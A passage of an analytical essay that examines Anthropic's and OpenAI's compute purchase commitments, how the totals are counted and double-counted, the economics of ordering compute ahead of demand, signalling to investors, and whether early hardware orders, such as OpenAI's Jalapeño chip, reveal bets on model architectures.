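111.1 (Google) + 110 (Amazon) + 31.4 (Microsoft) + 161.2 (Broadcom) + 84.5 (xAI) + 20 (AMD) = 518.2

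The first four items make up 80% of the sum, which matches the share that Anthropic described as non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. But the xAI figure was a ceiling, and the agreements behind it were largely cancellable. Reuters reported that Anthropic expected to spend "at least" $518 billion, but the firm commitments were closer to $414 billion. The Information's separate total of $517 billion may cover different contracts, so its closeness to Reuters' figure doesn't confirm either.

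The public version in October gave more detail but left the totals in its table of commitments blank, so readers calculated their own. Forlini arrived at $542 billion to $567 billion by adding $417 billion of deals to an estimated $125 billion to $150 billion for extra TPU capacity between 2028 and 2031. She describes the $417 billion as one deal signed on 31 December 2025, but it is more likely a total for many deals, since the Google and Amazon agreements date from March and April 2026. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) put the commitments at roughly $800 billion.

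The amounts in the October version can produce almost any of these figures, depending on where the reader stops adding.

| Item added | Running total |
|---|---|
| Minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft | $269 billion |
| Leases signed but not begun at 30 June | $591 billion |
| The ceiling on spending with SpaceX | $711 billion |
| The estimate for extra TPU capacity | $836 billion to $861 billion |

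Some of these items may overlap, and they range from a firm minimum to a rough forecast. Zinner warned at the time that adding them up wouldn't show how much Anthropic must pay regardless of use. Figures for a single supplier can be just as hard to interpret. The Information had reported that Anthropic committed to spend $200 billion on Google's cloud and chips, nearly twice the minimum in the prospectus. Both figures could be right, because Google also supplies some of the extra TPU capacity.

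Anthropic's November amendments gave a company-wide total. On 2 November, the company put its purchase commitments and leases at $895.4 billion, including those signed after 30 September, and raised the Google minimum by $6.8 billion, as Rijo reports. Eight days later the total was $900.9 billion. AIStockWire traces $245 billion of Anthropic's commitments to contracts signed or amended after June, so an estimate based on the summer's documents would have been much too low. The November total may not be final either, since the cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) warns that the information "is not complete and may be changed."

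### OpenAI's commitments

OpenAI has no public filing, so outsiders have to piece its obligations together from suppliers' accounts and company announcements. AIStockWire counts $730.4 billion of signed contracts:

| Supplier | Amount | Can OpenAI cancel? |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | about $300 billion | Not disclosed |
| Microsoft | $250 billion | Not disclosed |
| Amazon | about $138 billion | Not disclosed |
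| CoreWeave and Cerebras | $42.4 billion | Partly |

The Amazon figure is the $248 billion that AIStockWire lists for Amazon minus Anthropic's $110 billion. For 94% of OpenAI's total, the public documents don't show whether OpenAI could leave or what leaving would cost, so its contracts may be as strict as Anthropic's.

The Oracle contract became public in stages. In June 2025, Oracle disclosed that an unnamed customer would bring it more than $30 billion a year from its 2028 financial year. Its signed but undelivered sales then rose from $138 billion to $455 billion in one quarter, and press reports identified OpenAI as the buyer of about $300 billion of computing power over roughly five years. OpenAI made the Microsoft commitment in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's compute.

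Some headline commitments are not binding. In September 2025, Nvidia and OpenAI announced a letter of intent to deploy at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia's systems, with Nvidia investing up to $100 billion in OpenAI in stages as each gigawatt came into use. Many news reports treated it as a $100 billion deal, but two months later Nvidia warned in its quarterly report that there was no assurance of a final agreement. In February 2026, Nvidia bought $30 billion of OpenAI's shares as part of a larger funding round, and OpenAI announced that it would use 5 gigawatts of Nvidia capacity, 3 for inference and 2 for training. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in March that the full $100 billion was probably "not in the cards." Counting the letter of intent as 10 gigawatts of purchases would have given twice the capacity that OpenAI announced in February.

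OpenAI has also given a lower figure for its overall plans. In November 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, cited commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. The following February, CNBC reported that the company was telling investors to expect about $600 billion of compute spending by 2030. Part of the drop comes from the shorter period. At an even rate, $1.4 trillion over eight years would be about $875 billion over five, so $600 billion still looks like a reduction of around a third. If spending were to rise steeply over the eight years, less of the $1.4 trillion would fall before 2030, which could explain the rest of the gap. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI cancelled anything, because the $1.4 trillion included both signed contracts and plans.

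Some of OpenAI's signed or announced deals also depend on third parties. The Information reported that OpenAI's plan to make its own chips with Broadcom faced an $18 billion financing problem, because Broadcom would finance production only if Microsoft agreed to buy roughly 40% of the chips. OpenAI might therefore not get the chips on time even if it still wants all of them.

### Suppliers' backlogs

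Suppliers report signed sales they haven't yet delivered as "remaining performance obligations", often called backlog. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Lists Remaining Performance Obligations and Commitments* (2026) defines the term as a measure of customer arrangements not yet recognized as revenue. When a cloud company signs a ten-year contract for $100 billion, that sum enters the backlog, and the company moves part of it to revenue each quarter as it delivers capacity.

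American accounting rules make a supplier's backlog a better guide than a press release to how much of a commitment is binding. The supplier may include only the part of a contract that binds both sides, so it should leave out any years that the customer could cancel without a substantial penalty. If Oracle followed the rules, much of the OpenAI contract is binding on paper, but that doesn't mean OpenAI will have the money to pay.

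Backlog reveals little about individual customers, though. Cape Fear Advisors notes in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* that Anthropic's two biggest suppliers, Google and Amazon, report its contracts only as part of larger totals, while smaller suppliers name the deal. Companies occasionally disclose one customer's share of their backlog. Microsoft told investors in January 2026 that OpenAI accounted for about 45% of its $625 billion commercial backlog, or around $280 billion, which is consistent with a $250 billion commitment on top of older contracts. Amazon reported a cloud backlog of about $578 billion at the end of September. If that includes nearly all of the $248 billion on AIStockWire's list, two customers account for over 40% of the backlog.

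Backlog also depends on how quickly capacity is delivered. According to Sean, Microsoft told investors in October that some of the GPU capacity it rents from other companies was arriving late. Late delivery keeps the backlog high, so a large backlog can mean strong demand, slow construction or both.

### Counting the same chips twice

The same chips can appear in several companies' accounts. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, the financing before the filing* traces one of Anthropic's chip leases through the reports of Google, Broadcom, Anthropic and Apollo, an investment firm that acted as a lender. Each company correctly reports its own part, but an observer who added the loan, Broadcom's guarantee, the chip sale and the rent would count roughly the same equipment four times.

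Including data-centre leases in a total can also count the same money twice. A cloud company may lease a data centre, fill it with chips and rent the result to a developer, whose payments then cover the building's rent. AIStockWire therefore excludes $201 billion of data-centre leases from its $1.57 trillion total for the industry. But it includes ceilings at face value, so the total is still higher than what buyers have to spend.

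Plans overlap with the contracts that carry them out. Stargate, the infrastructure project that OpenAI announced with partners in January 2025, had a headline figure of $500 billion. Oracle's roughly $300 billion contract with OpenAI is part of Stargate, so adding the two would count the Oracle contract twice. The gigawatts in the Nvidia letter of intent could also have been counted twice, because Nvidia's systems would have needed space in data centres that OpenAI might already have been renting from someone else.

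### Comparing many years of payments with one year of revenue

Anthropic's $900.9 billion is about thirteen times its annualised revenue of $68 billion in the third quarter of 2026. This ratio can seem more alarming than it should because it compares up to nineteen years of payments with one year of sales. The dates that EconoTimes reports from the 10 November amendment allow a better comparison.

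| Period | Payments | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $71 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | $117 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | about $449 billion | $30 billion |

In the first year, the payments roughly equal Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate. The company also held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments, so it could pay that year's bill even if sales stopped growing. The following three years would be harder to cover. If revenue stayed at $68 billion and Anthropic had no other expenses, payments at the average rate would use up those reserves by about the middle of 2030. Anthropic does have other expenses, so it needs substantial growth or new capital well before then, unless much of the conditional capacity never arrives.

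Anthropic's payments after 2030 are less informative about its plans for AI. If the minimums owed to Google, Amazon and Microsoft are spread evenly over time, they account for about $118 billion of these payments. Much of the rest probably goes to renting buildings and buying power, since Global Data Center Hub finds that some of Anthropic's power deals run for 20 years, four times as long as its chip leases.

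## Why would a developer commit to more compute than its products need?

At the end of June 2026, Anthropic's customers had committed to about $10.8 billion of future business, according to Kahn. By 2 November, Anthropic's own purchase commitments and leases had reached about $895.4 billion, as Rijo reports. The comparison is a little unfair, because about 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that pay for what they use and promise little in advance. Still, a developer needs some reason to commit to far more compute than its customers use. It may want bigger training runs, more experiments, or AI systems that do research themselves. It may expect many more customers, or fear a shortage. It may also want to keep chips from its rivals, or to impress investors, suppliers or governments.

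### Ordering before demand is known

Large data centres take years to build, so a developer has to order compute long before it knows how much its customers will want. Economists call this the newsvendor problem, after a seller who buys newspapers in the morning and can't sell the leftovers the next day.

Suppose a unit of compute costs 1, earns 2 if a customer buys it, and earns nothing if it sits idle. An extra unit is worth ordering as long as the developer has a better than even chance of selling it. The best order therefore equals median demand, the level that actual demand has an even chance of exceeding.

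Now suppose that researchers can use the leftover units, and that each is worth 0.6 to them. Ordering a unit too many now costs the developer only 0.4, so it can take more risk. If p is the chance of selling the last unit, the developer should keep ordering until:

2 × p + 0.6 × (1 − p) = 1, which gives p ≈ 0.29

At that point there is a 71% chance that customers won't need the last unit, so the best order has risen to about the 71st percentile of demand.

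A hypothetical developer's customers use 2 gigawatts today. Its median forecast for three years from now is 5 gigawatts, with a one in ten chance of less than 2.5 and a one in ten chance of more than 10. Demand follows a lognormal curve, which has a longer tail on the high side. The first row of the table shows the basic case, and each later row changes one assumption.

| Assumption | Percentile of demand | Best order |
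|---|---|---|
| Idle compute is worthless | 50th | 5.0 GW |
| Idle compute is worth 0.6 to researchers | 71st | 6.8 GW |
| The developer can cancel unwanted units for a fee of 0.2 | 83rd | 8.4 GW |
| A unit earns 6.8 when sold | 85th | 8.8 GW |
| Turning a customer away also loses 1 in later sales | 67th | 6.3 GW |
| Last-minute compute is always available at 1.5 | 33rd | 4.0 GW |

In the second row, the developer orders more than three times the compute its customers use today. On average, 1.9 of the 6.8 gigawatts would end up with researchers. Yet this developer would never buy compute for research alone, because it gets back only 0.6 for every 1 it spends on that. A company can therefore have good reason to place a very large order and do a great deal of research with it, even if research was never the aim.

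The earnings of 6.8 come from Anthropic's results for the first half of 2026. Kahn reports that the company had revenue of $16.3 billion and spent $2.4 billion serving customers. The next unit would probably earn less than that average, because Anthropic also has to pay for sales and may need to cut prices to find more customers.

The last row shows why a cautious buyer might deliberately order too little compute. If it can always rent more at the last minute, a shortage only means paying a higher price. Anthropic relied on short-term compute in the third quarter, using $5.0 billion of it. Rijo reports that Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million, which the company attributed mainly to that compute and to $2.0 billion of charges for a donation scheme. Last-minute compute is also hardest to find when every developer wants it at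 once.

### When research is the aim

If research is worth at least what the compute costs, a developer can't lose by ordering more, so only money and supply limit the order. Anthropic seems to be closer to this case than to the one where idle compute is worth 0.6. In the first half of 2026, it spent most of its compute on R&D while capping customers' usage at busy times. If a chip were worth 2 serving customers and only 0.6 in research, Anthropic should have moved chips to customers until it no longer needed the caps. Some chips may have been hard to move, and Axios reports that Anthropic already schedules training around peak hours. Even so, a company that valued research only as a use for leftover compute probably wouldn't divide its compute this way.

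Bigger final training runs account for only a small part of that research. Epoch AI finds that the compute used for frontier training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year, although it has little data on the newest models. OpenAI's total compute has grown about fourfold a year. Final runs took about 7% of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024. If they grew fivefold a year and the total grew fourfold, their share after three years would be:

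7% × (5 ÷ 4)³ ≈ 14%

The other 86% would still go to customers and other research. Experiments are a better explanation, partly because they have to grow along with the final run. Some problems appear only in very large models, so a trial on a very small one may not reveal them. Spending on experiments is hard to isolate, though. Kahn puts Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs for R&D at $9.7 billion for the half-year, but the company's entire compute and infrastructure bill was $8.9 billion. The $9.7 billion probably includes salaries and other research costs.

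AI systems that do research could need far more compute than either. Today, a laboratory can run only as many experiments as its staff can design and interpret. If AI agents took over that work, chips would become the main limit, and the agents would also need chips to run on. Booth (2026), in *Inside the Race to Make AI Build Itself*, describes Anthropic and OpenAI as racing to automate AI research.

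Anthropic has been unusually open about this aim. Mowshowitz, who read the prospectus closely, concludes that the company's core business plan is "closing the loop", meaning that AI models would develop their own successors. In his reading, Anthropic also claims that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. Rijo quotes a new passage in the November amendment, where Anthropic says it "may imminently meet" its safety policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Meeting that definition would trigger additional rules under the policy.

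Anthropic's other statements fit the prospectus. *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. It says the trend, "given enough compute", points to a system that could design its successor without human help, though this is not inevitable. In September, Anthropic said that Claude was leading a quarter of the work on building its next models, according to CNA's *Anthropic says AI systems moving towards building themselves* (2026).

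A prospectus is better evidence than an interview, because investors can sue over misleading statements in it. But its list of risks covers many things that may never happen, and Anthropic has a reason to make its prospects sound exciting, because the document is meant to sell shares. The passages are strong evidence that Anthropic intends to automate research, but much weaker evidence about its contracts, because none of them gives a figure for the compute automation would take. Better AI researchers might also find ways to get the same results from fewer chips.

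### More customers, and insurance against shortage

Anthropic's sales growth alone could justify large compute orders. Its revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17.0 billion a year later. Rijo also cites a net revenue retention of about 900%, which means existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year before. A company growing this fast would take a serious risk by ordering only as much compute as its customers use now.

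Assuming that such growth will continue would be just as reckless. Kahn quotes Anthropic as expecting its growth rate to "decline over time". The company has started offering lower prices to businesses that accept multi-year contracts with minimum payments. These contracts move some of the risk of ordering too much compute from Anthropic to its customers.

A developer may also order more compute than it expects to need in case compute later becomes more expensive or harder to get. The hourly price of a GPU rose by about 30% in early 2026, according to Epoch AI, so companies that had ordered too little had to pay more for the rest. Anthropic also depends on Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which supply it, invest in it, buy its products and compete with it. Forlini quotes Anthropic's warning that these companies could "prioritize their own compute needs". Spreading orders over many suppliers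 reduces the damage if one of them does so.

A developer may also order more compute than it needs because some orders could fail. In early November, about 24% of Anthropic's commitments were conditional or open to termination. If Anthropic expected to lose all of that capacity, it would have to order about $131 of compute for every $100 it needed. An outsider who treated the full $131 as a forecast of use would overstate the company's planned use by nearly a third.

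### Amodei's warning and OpenAI's memo

Anthropic and OpenAI have argued in public about how much compute to order. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that some companies were "YOLO-ing", or taking reckless risks, and that he was very concerned. Two months later he said that some competitors "have not written down the spreadsheet" and didn't understand the danger. Key Context's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* quotes both remarks and interprets the first as aimed at OpenAI. Axios reports that Amodei has also said there is "no hedge on earth" that would save a company from bankruptcy if it bought too much compute and demand fell short.

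Fast growth makes this danger worse. Suppose a developer has $10 billion of yearly revenue and needs $1 of compute for every $2 of revenue. It expects revenue to grow tenfold next year, so it orders $50 billion of compute for that year. If revenue only triples, to $30 billion, the developer loses $20 billion, or twice its previous year's revenue.

Ordering too little compute costs even more on paper. If the developer prepares for revenue to triple, it orders $15 billion of compute and can sell $30 billion of services. If demand then grows tenfold, it makes a profit of $15 billion instead of $50 billion, missing out on $35 billion. It would still be in business, though, which might not be true if it lost $20 billion. The newsvendor calculation ignores this difference because it counts a dollar lost and a dollar never earned as equally bad. Two companies with identical forecasts could therefore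 place very different orders if one feared bankruptcy more.

OpenAI took the other side in a memo to its investors in April 2026, with the subject line "Compute is the ballgame." Key Context, which reviewed the memo, reports that OpenAI planned to have 30 gigawatts by 2030 and called its lead over Anthropic "materially ahead and widening". OpenAI estimated that Anthropic would have 3 to 4 gigawatts at the end of 2026 and 7 to 8 a year later. OpenAI said the lead mattered because "compute is now a product constraint."

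OpenAI's memo to its investors explains the commitment mostly in terms of customers. OpenAI told them that a company short of compute would eventually struggle to serve users and improve its products, and that its own capacity let it offer its tools to hundreds of millions of people. OpenAI may have understated its interest in research because investors like to hear about sales, but the memo is still evidence against treating 30 gigawatts as a research plan.

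The estimate of Anthropic's capacity soon looked too low. In May, after Anthropic had signed new deals with Amazon, Google and SpaceX, Epoch AI cited outside forecasts that both companies would have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of the year.

Key Context argued that events were proving OpenAI right, and Anthropic did run short of compute in 2026. But this doesn't show that OpenAI's bet was wise. If a large order carried a one-in-five risk of bankruptcy, it would still turn out well four times in five. Anthropic's later contracts also don't show that Amodei changed his mind. The company's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $68 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so a buyer following the same cautious rule would have ordered more than seven times as much.

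### Capacity as a weapon

A developer could also order compute to hurt its competitors, either by discouraging them from expanding or by leaving them too few chips.

The economist Avinash Dixit explained in 1980 how capacity can discourage a rival. A company that hasn't yet rented its compute will serve customers only if the price covers the rent, which is 1 per unit in the earlier example, but a company with a take-or-pay contract owes the rent anyway, so it gains from selling a unit even at 0.5. A rival that knows about the contract can expect a price war and may decide to stay small. The threat works only if the company can't get out of the payments, since it would otherwise cancel the compute rather than sell it at a loss. In Dixit's model, a company never builds capacity that it would leave idle once a rival arrived, because the rival would know this and the extra capacity wouldn't deter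 it.

Some of OpenAI's conduct fits this pattern. Axios reports that when Anthropic capped usage during peak hours, OpenAI said it would double its own limits. But a company with spare capacity would do the same just to win customers. If OpenAI hoped to discourage Anthropic, it failed, since Anthropic agreed to multi-gigawatt expansions with Amazon and Google in April alone.

The evidence that developers deliberately buy up compute to keep it from rivals rests mainly on the effects of their purchases. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis warned that Anthropic might have to settle for lower-quality compute as OpenAI secured the best. Epoch AI considers the two companies the most likely cause of the tight market in 2026. But buying a scarce product leaves less for others whatever the buyer's motive. OpenAI and Anthropic together used only 15 to 20% of the world's working compute at the end of 2025,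 too little to corner the whole market, although they may have had a larger share of the big new sites. The clearest evidence of hoarding would be a developer that paid for idle chips and refused to sublet them. SpaceX has instead rented Colossus to Anthropic, a direct competitor of its own xAI.

### Signals and cheap talk

Commitments also influence investors, suppliers and governments. Michael Spence showed in *Job Market Signaling* (1973) how an action that takes money or effort can reveal something that words can't. In his example, employers can't see how able an applicant is, but able people find education easier to complete. A degree can separate able applicants from others, even if they learned nothing useful, because less able people would find getting one too hard to be worthwhile.

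A take-or-pay contract can work the same way. Suppose the contract costs $10 billion a year. A developer confident of its sales expects to earn $20 billion a year from the capacity. A developer that doubts its sales expects $4 billion, so it would lose $6 billion a year by signing. The contract is then a credible sign of confidence, unless impressing investors is worth more than $6 billion a year to the second developer, as it might be if that developer is about to raise tens of billions.

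Supplier financing makes a compute commitment a weaker signal of the developer's confidence. Forlini lists potential financing of $42 billion from Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon for Anthropic's infrastructure. Anthropic would have to repay what it borrowed, but if it failed, its lenders would bear part of the loss. A developer with doubts would therefore risk less of its owners' money by signing.

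Economists use the term "cheap talk" for statements that are free to make and bind nobody. A letter of intent or a target for 2030 comes close to this. OpenAI's 30 gigawatts were largely a plan. The company had identified a little over 8 gigawatts, and a source told Key Context that the company could see where another 14 might come from, which leaves nearly 8 with no stated source. The memo carried some legal risk, since a company that misleads investors can be sued, but missing a target four years away seldom leads to a lawsuit.

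Cheap talk can still be informative when both sides want the listener to know the truth. A developer that will need 10 gigawatts wants its suppliers to believe it and prepare enough factories and power. But if the suppliers pay for those factories, the developer gains from exaggerating, because it would have plenty of capacity to choose from at lower prices and the suppliers would be left with any surplus. Suppliers can protect themselves by asking for a deposit or a minimum payment, which turns the talk into a costly signal.

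Large totals are also aimed at governments, which influence permits, power connections and trade rules. President Trump announced Stargate at the White House alongside the heads of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank. The $500 billion figure suited both the companies and the president, and neither had to show that signed contracts supported all of it. This is a reason to discount the figure, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI later signed binding contracts, which commit it to far more spending than an announcement does.

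Large commitments can also put investors off. Axios cites a Bloomberg report that OpenAI's heavy spending had reduced demand for its shares, while investors credited Anthropic with discipline. Around the same time, OpenAI was presenting its capacity to investors as an advantage.

Even a perfectly credible signal would not show how a developer plans to use the compute. A developer confident in its future research and one confident in its future sales could both sign the same $10 billion contract.

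### How far a contract should change an observer's mind

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs, shows how little a contract's size can settle. Suppose an observer thinks that a developer will use a new contract either mainly for research or mainly for customers, and considers the two equally likely. The observer judges that a developer planning research would sign a contract this large 80% of the time, and that one expecting more customers would do so 70% of the time. After seeing the contract, the observer's belief in research should be:

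0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.7) ≈ 53%

The contract barely changes the estimate, because its size is almost as likely under one explanation as under the other. How surprising the contract is doesn't matter, so the estimate would still be 53% if the two likelihoods were 8% and 7%.

Now suppose the observer learns that the site will have a high-capacity network joining tens of thousands of chips. Perhaps 60% of sites meant for research would have one, and 20% of sites meant for customers. Starting again from even odds:

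0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.2) = 75%

If the observer learned that the site had no such network, the belief would fall to 33%. With both the large contract and the network, it would be 77%, provided that size alone doesn't make a site more likely to have such a network. These percentages are invented, and another observer could reasonably choose others. An observer who started at 25% instead of 50% would reach only 50% after learning about the network.

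The number of explanations also matters. Suppose the observer adds insurance against shortage and a wish to impress investors to research and customer growth, and gives each of the four explanations a 25% chance. If the probability of a large contract is 0.8 under research, 0.7 under customer growth, 0.8 under insurance and 0.5 under a wish to impress, then seeing one raises the observer's belief in research only from 25% to 29%, and belief in insurance by the same amount.

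An observer who counts related contracts as independent evidence can become overconfident. Suppose each of ten large contracts has a likelihood of 0.8 if the research explanation is true and 0.7 if it is not. Treating the contracts as independent would raise the probability of that explanation from 50% to 79%. But if all ten are based on a single forecast of customer demand, the later contracts add almost nothing, and the probability should stay close to 53%.

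## Does hardware ordered years ahead reveal a bet on a model architecture?

A developer that orders hardware years in advance might already know which architecture, or mathematical design, its future models will use. Nearly all leading language models are transformers, in which an operation called attention lets each token draw on the tokens before it. The boldest interpretation of early hardware orders is that developers have found architectures they haven't released and are building data centres to suit them. A developer that had found something better than the transformer would have good reason to keep it secret.

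The public evidence doesn't support the idea that hardware ordered years ahead reveals a bet on a model architecture. The earliest commitments are to power and buildings, which suit any architecture. Chips do limit a model's design, but the chips developers have publicly described all suit kinds of model that are already on sale.

### What developers decide first

Developers usually commit first to whatever takes longest to build.

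| Choice | Lead time | What it could reveal about a model's design |
|---|---|---|
| Power and land | Two to four years | Nothing |
| Building and cooling | One to 3.6 years | Almost nothing |
| Chip design | Two to three years | The arithmetic, memory and number formats that the designers expected models to need |
| Chip orders | Months to five years | Which chips the developer expects to suit its models |
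| Network layout | About three months | How many chips will work closely together |
| Allocation of running chips | Hours | Which models are running, though outsiders can't see this |

The building times come from GlobeSt's reporting on large facilities, and the three months for installing new chips is Epoch AI's assumption. For chip design, the best public example is Jalapeño, OpenAI's first custom chip. ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) dates the concept to late 2024 and the finished design to late 2025. OpenAI plans to install the first chips by the end of 2026, and Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, expect most of the 2027 output to come late that year. OpenAI advertises a nine-month design time, but that counts only from the first detailed description of the circuits.

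The stages overlap, and a company that designs its own chip has to begin at about the same time it starts looking for power. Custom chips are therefore the best place to look for an early bet on an architecture.

AI developers can order other companies' chips before the designs are finished. By August 2026, Anthropic had secured about 3.5 gigawatts of next-generation TPU capacity for 2027, 鲍 reports in the Chinese news article *Anthropic自研芯片落子*. Anthropic's prospectus also describes TPU capacity that starts as late as 2031. Google probably hasn't finished designing the chips it will deliver then, so Anthropic can't have matched them closely to a model.

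Delaying the choice of chips also leaves most of the money uncommitted. 22V Research's *Back Data Infrastructure / Commodities* (2026) puts recent deals for capacity with Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems installed at about $16 million per megawatt per year. A powered shell, a building with electricity but no chips, costs about $2 million. A developer can therefore secure a site for about an eighth of the eventual yearly cost and choose the chips once it knows more about its models.

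### Generators that suit any model

In late September 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay $3.4 billion for 1.7 gigawatts of gas-fired generators and their installation. The Financial Times reported the deal in November and called it the biggest known purchase of power equipment by an AI company. Stan (2026) writes in *Anthropic buys $3.4bn of gas generators, FT reports* that the seller, OnePWR Solutions of Texas, had ordered the generators from Caterpillar about two years earlier but needed money to complete the purchase. Anthropic had planned to buy electricity from OnePWR but took over the orders instead.

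*Anthropic inks $3.4 billion deal for gas-powered data centers* (Hong, 2026) reports that the generators should become available within the next two years. By then, up to four years will have passed since the original order. OnePWR doesn't make AI models, so that order can't have reflected a plan for a new architecture.

Anthropic's decision to take over the orders reveals no more about its models. If all the power went to computing equipment, the generators could run about 1.2 million H100s, or enough GB200s to equal 2.1 million H100s. They could equally well power TPUs or a chip nobody has designed yet. The price works out at $2 billion per gigawatt, about 5% of Epoch AI's estimate of the cost of building a gigawatt of capacity. The purchase is good evidence that Anthropic expects to need a lot of electricity soon and doesn't want to wait for the grid. Hong also reports Anthropic's warning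 that turbines, generators and substations can take years to obtain, which is reason enough to buy early.

### How chips limit models

Memory limits how large a model can be. Even a mixture-of-experts model has to fit in memory as a whole, because any token might need any of its weights. The chips that hold the weights exchange results many times for each token, which is fast within a group of tightly linked chips and slower outside it.

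Suppose half of a group's memory holds weights, at half a byte (four bits) each, and the rest holds users' conversations. A group with one terabyte of memory can then hold a model with one trillion weights.

| Linked group | Memory | Largest model, in weights |
|---|---|---|
| 8 H100s | 0.64 TB | 0.64 trillion |
| 128 Jalapeño chips | 30 TB | 30 trillion |
| 1,152 TPU 8i chips | 332 TB | 332 trillion |
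| 2,048 Jalapeño chips | 475 TB | 475 trillion |

The biggest groups of chips could hold models hundreds of times larger than Kimi K2.6, but that doesn't show that OpenAI or Google is planning such a model. A large group also gives each user faster answers, because more chips share the work of reading the weights, and it leaves more memory for long conversations.

Shan and colleagues estimate that Jalapeño's fast network accounts for only about 10% of the whole system's cost. They argue that the network gives flexibility for future models with 10 to 20 trillion weights, or for contexts of 2 to 4 million tokens. A model with 20 trillion weights would take up 10 of the 30 terabytes in a 128-chip group. If its cache grew at the same rate as Kimi K2.6's, a conversation of 4 million tokens would need 140 gigabytes. The remaining memory could then hold about 140 such conversations, or about 70,000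 conversations of 8,000 tokens. A larger model would probably need more cache per token, so both counts would be lower. The same memory could serve a very large model, very long contexts or many users, so an outsider can't tell which the designers had in mind.

Buying chips with large memories may even be weak evidence that a developer expects transformers to remain the standard. Researchers have developed architectures that compress everything a model has read into a summary of fixed size, which would remove the need for a growing cache. A developer that expected to switch to one of these would need less memory for long conversations.

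Number formats are more revealing, because a chip gains speed from a format only if it has circuits for that format. OpenAI's Jalapeño chip is fastest with MXFP4, in which small blocks of four-bit numbers share a scale factor. But GPT-OSS, an open model that OpenAI released in August 2025, already stored most of its weights in MXFP4 before OpenAI announced the chip, so the format didn't point to a secret design.

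Chips also run some model shapes more efficiently than others. If a chip multiplies matrices in blocks 256 numbers wide, a layer 300 wide needs two blocks and wastes 41% of the arithmetic. With blocks 64 wide, the waste falls to 6%. Model designers can avoid this waste by choosing widths that suit their chips, so the hardware often influences the model's design. Shan and colleagues note that TPUs and Trainium use very large blocks, while Jalapeño can handle small and awkward shapes. Jalapeño therefore reveals less about the models OpenAI expects to run.

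A few chips tie their buyers much more closely to one architecture. In 2024 Etched, a start-up, announced a chip that runs only transformers. A developer that bought it in quantity would be betting that transformers, today's main architecture, will last.

### The hardware lottery

In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), the computer scientist Sara Hooker wrote that a research idea wins the "hardware lottery" when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, even if other ideas are just as good. Researchers had worked out the main ingredients of deep neural networks by the end of the 1980s, but the networks became popular only in the 2010s, after researchers began training them on GPUs built for video games. In one of Hooker's examples, a 2012 project used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, researchers did the same task with two CPU cores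 and four GPUs.

Capsule networks are one idea that hardware may have held back. They were meant to recognise objects better from unfamiliar angles, but their operations run poorly on GPUs and TPUs, so large experiments are slow and expensive.

If Hooker is right, an outsider could predict something about future models from today's orders even if developers have no secret plan. Developers are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on chips that are very good at multiplying matrices. Researchers will get the fastest results from ideas that use those chips well, so the next successful architecture will probably still multiply a lot of matrices.

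Her argument is hard to test, because nobody knows which ideas would have won on different hardware. The lottery may also matter less to a rich developer now than it did in 2020. The Next Web's *Anthropic confirmed it is designing custom chips for Claude* puts the cost of designing an AI chip at roughly $500 million, about 5% of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. A developer with that budget could afford to design a chip for a promising idea that ran badly on existing ones.

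AI has also made it easier to write software for unusual chips. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports that a small set of outside and open models ran well on the chip within two months, with AI writing much of the code. OpenAI hadn't included these models in its original production plan. But better software can't add circuits that a chip lacks, so easier programming removes only part of the advantage that established ideas have.

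### What OpenAI's chip is for

In June 2026, OpenAI and Broadcom announced Jalapeño, a chip for running large language models. The announcement (OpenAI, 2026) offers evidence both for and against a bet on a particular architecture. OpenAI describes the chip as "informed by its roadmap of models", which presumably includes unreleased ones, but also as having "flexibility to work with all LLMs". In August it added that the chip "can support changing model architectures".

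Test results support OpenAI's claim that its Jalapeño chip is flexible, though the company has an obvious reason to make that claim. OpenAI ran GPT-OSS, DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2.5 on the chip, and according to ServeTheHome, none of them was designed together with it. At its peak, Jalapeño did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as the Nvidia systems in the comparison. Shan and colleagues, who watched some of the tests in OpenAI's laboratory, conclude that the chip is not specialised for OpenAI's models. They caution that OpenAI supplied all the numbers and that the tests left out long agent conversations. Those gaps matter more for judging the chip's speed than its ability to run different models.

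OpenAI's own models probably didn't use multi-head latent attention, the method DeepSeek R1 uses to compress its cache. Shan and colleagues report that OpenAI had no code for this method until it tested DeepSeek's model. An outsider could not have learned this from the chip, because the chip runs the method well.

OpenAI has also moved a model between two very different chips. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a fast coding model, on Cerebras's plate-sized chips, as Edwards (2026) reported in *OpenAI sidesteps Nvidia with unusually fast coding model on plate-sized chips*. By June the same model was running on samples of Jalapeño.

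Training also counts against the idea of a secret architecture. Jalapeño isn't designed for training new models, so OpenAI remains highly dependent on Nvidia, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026). Any new architecture would therefore have to run well enough on ordinary GPUs for OpenAI to train it there, even if it were cheaper to serve on Jalapeño.

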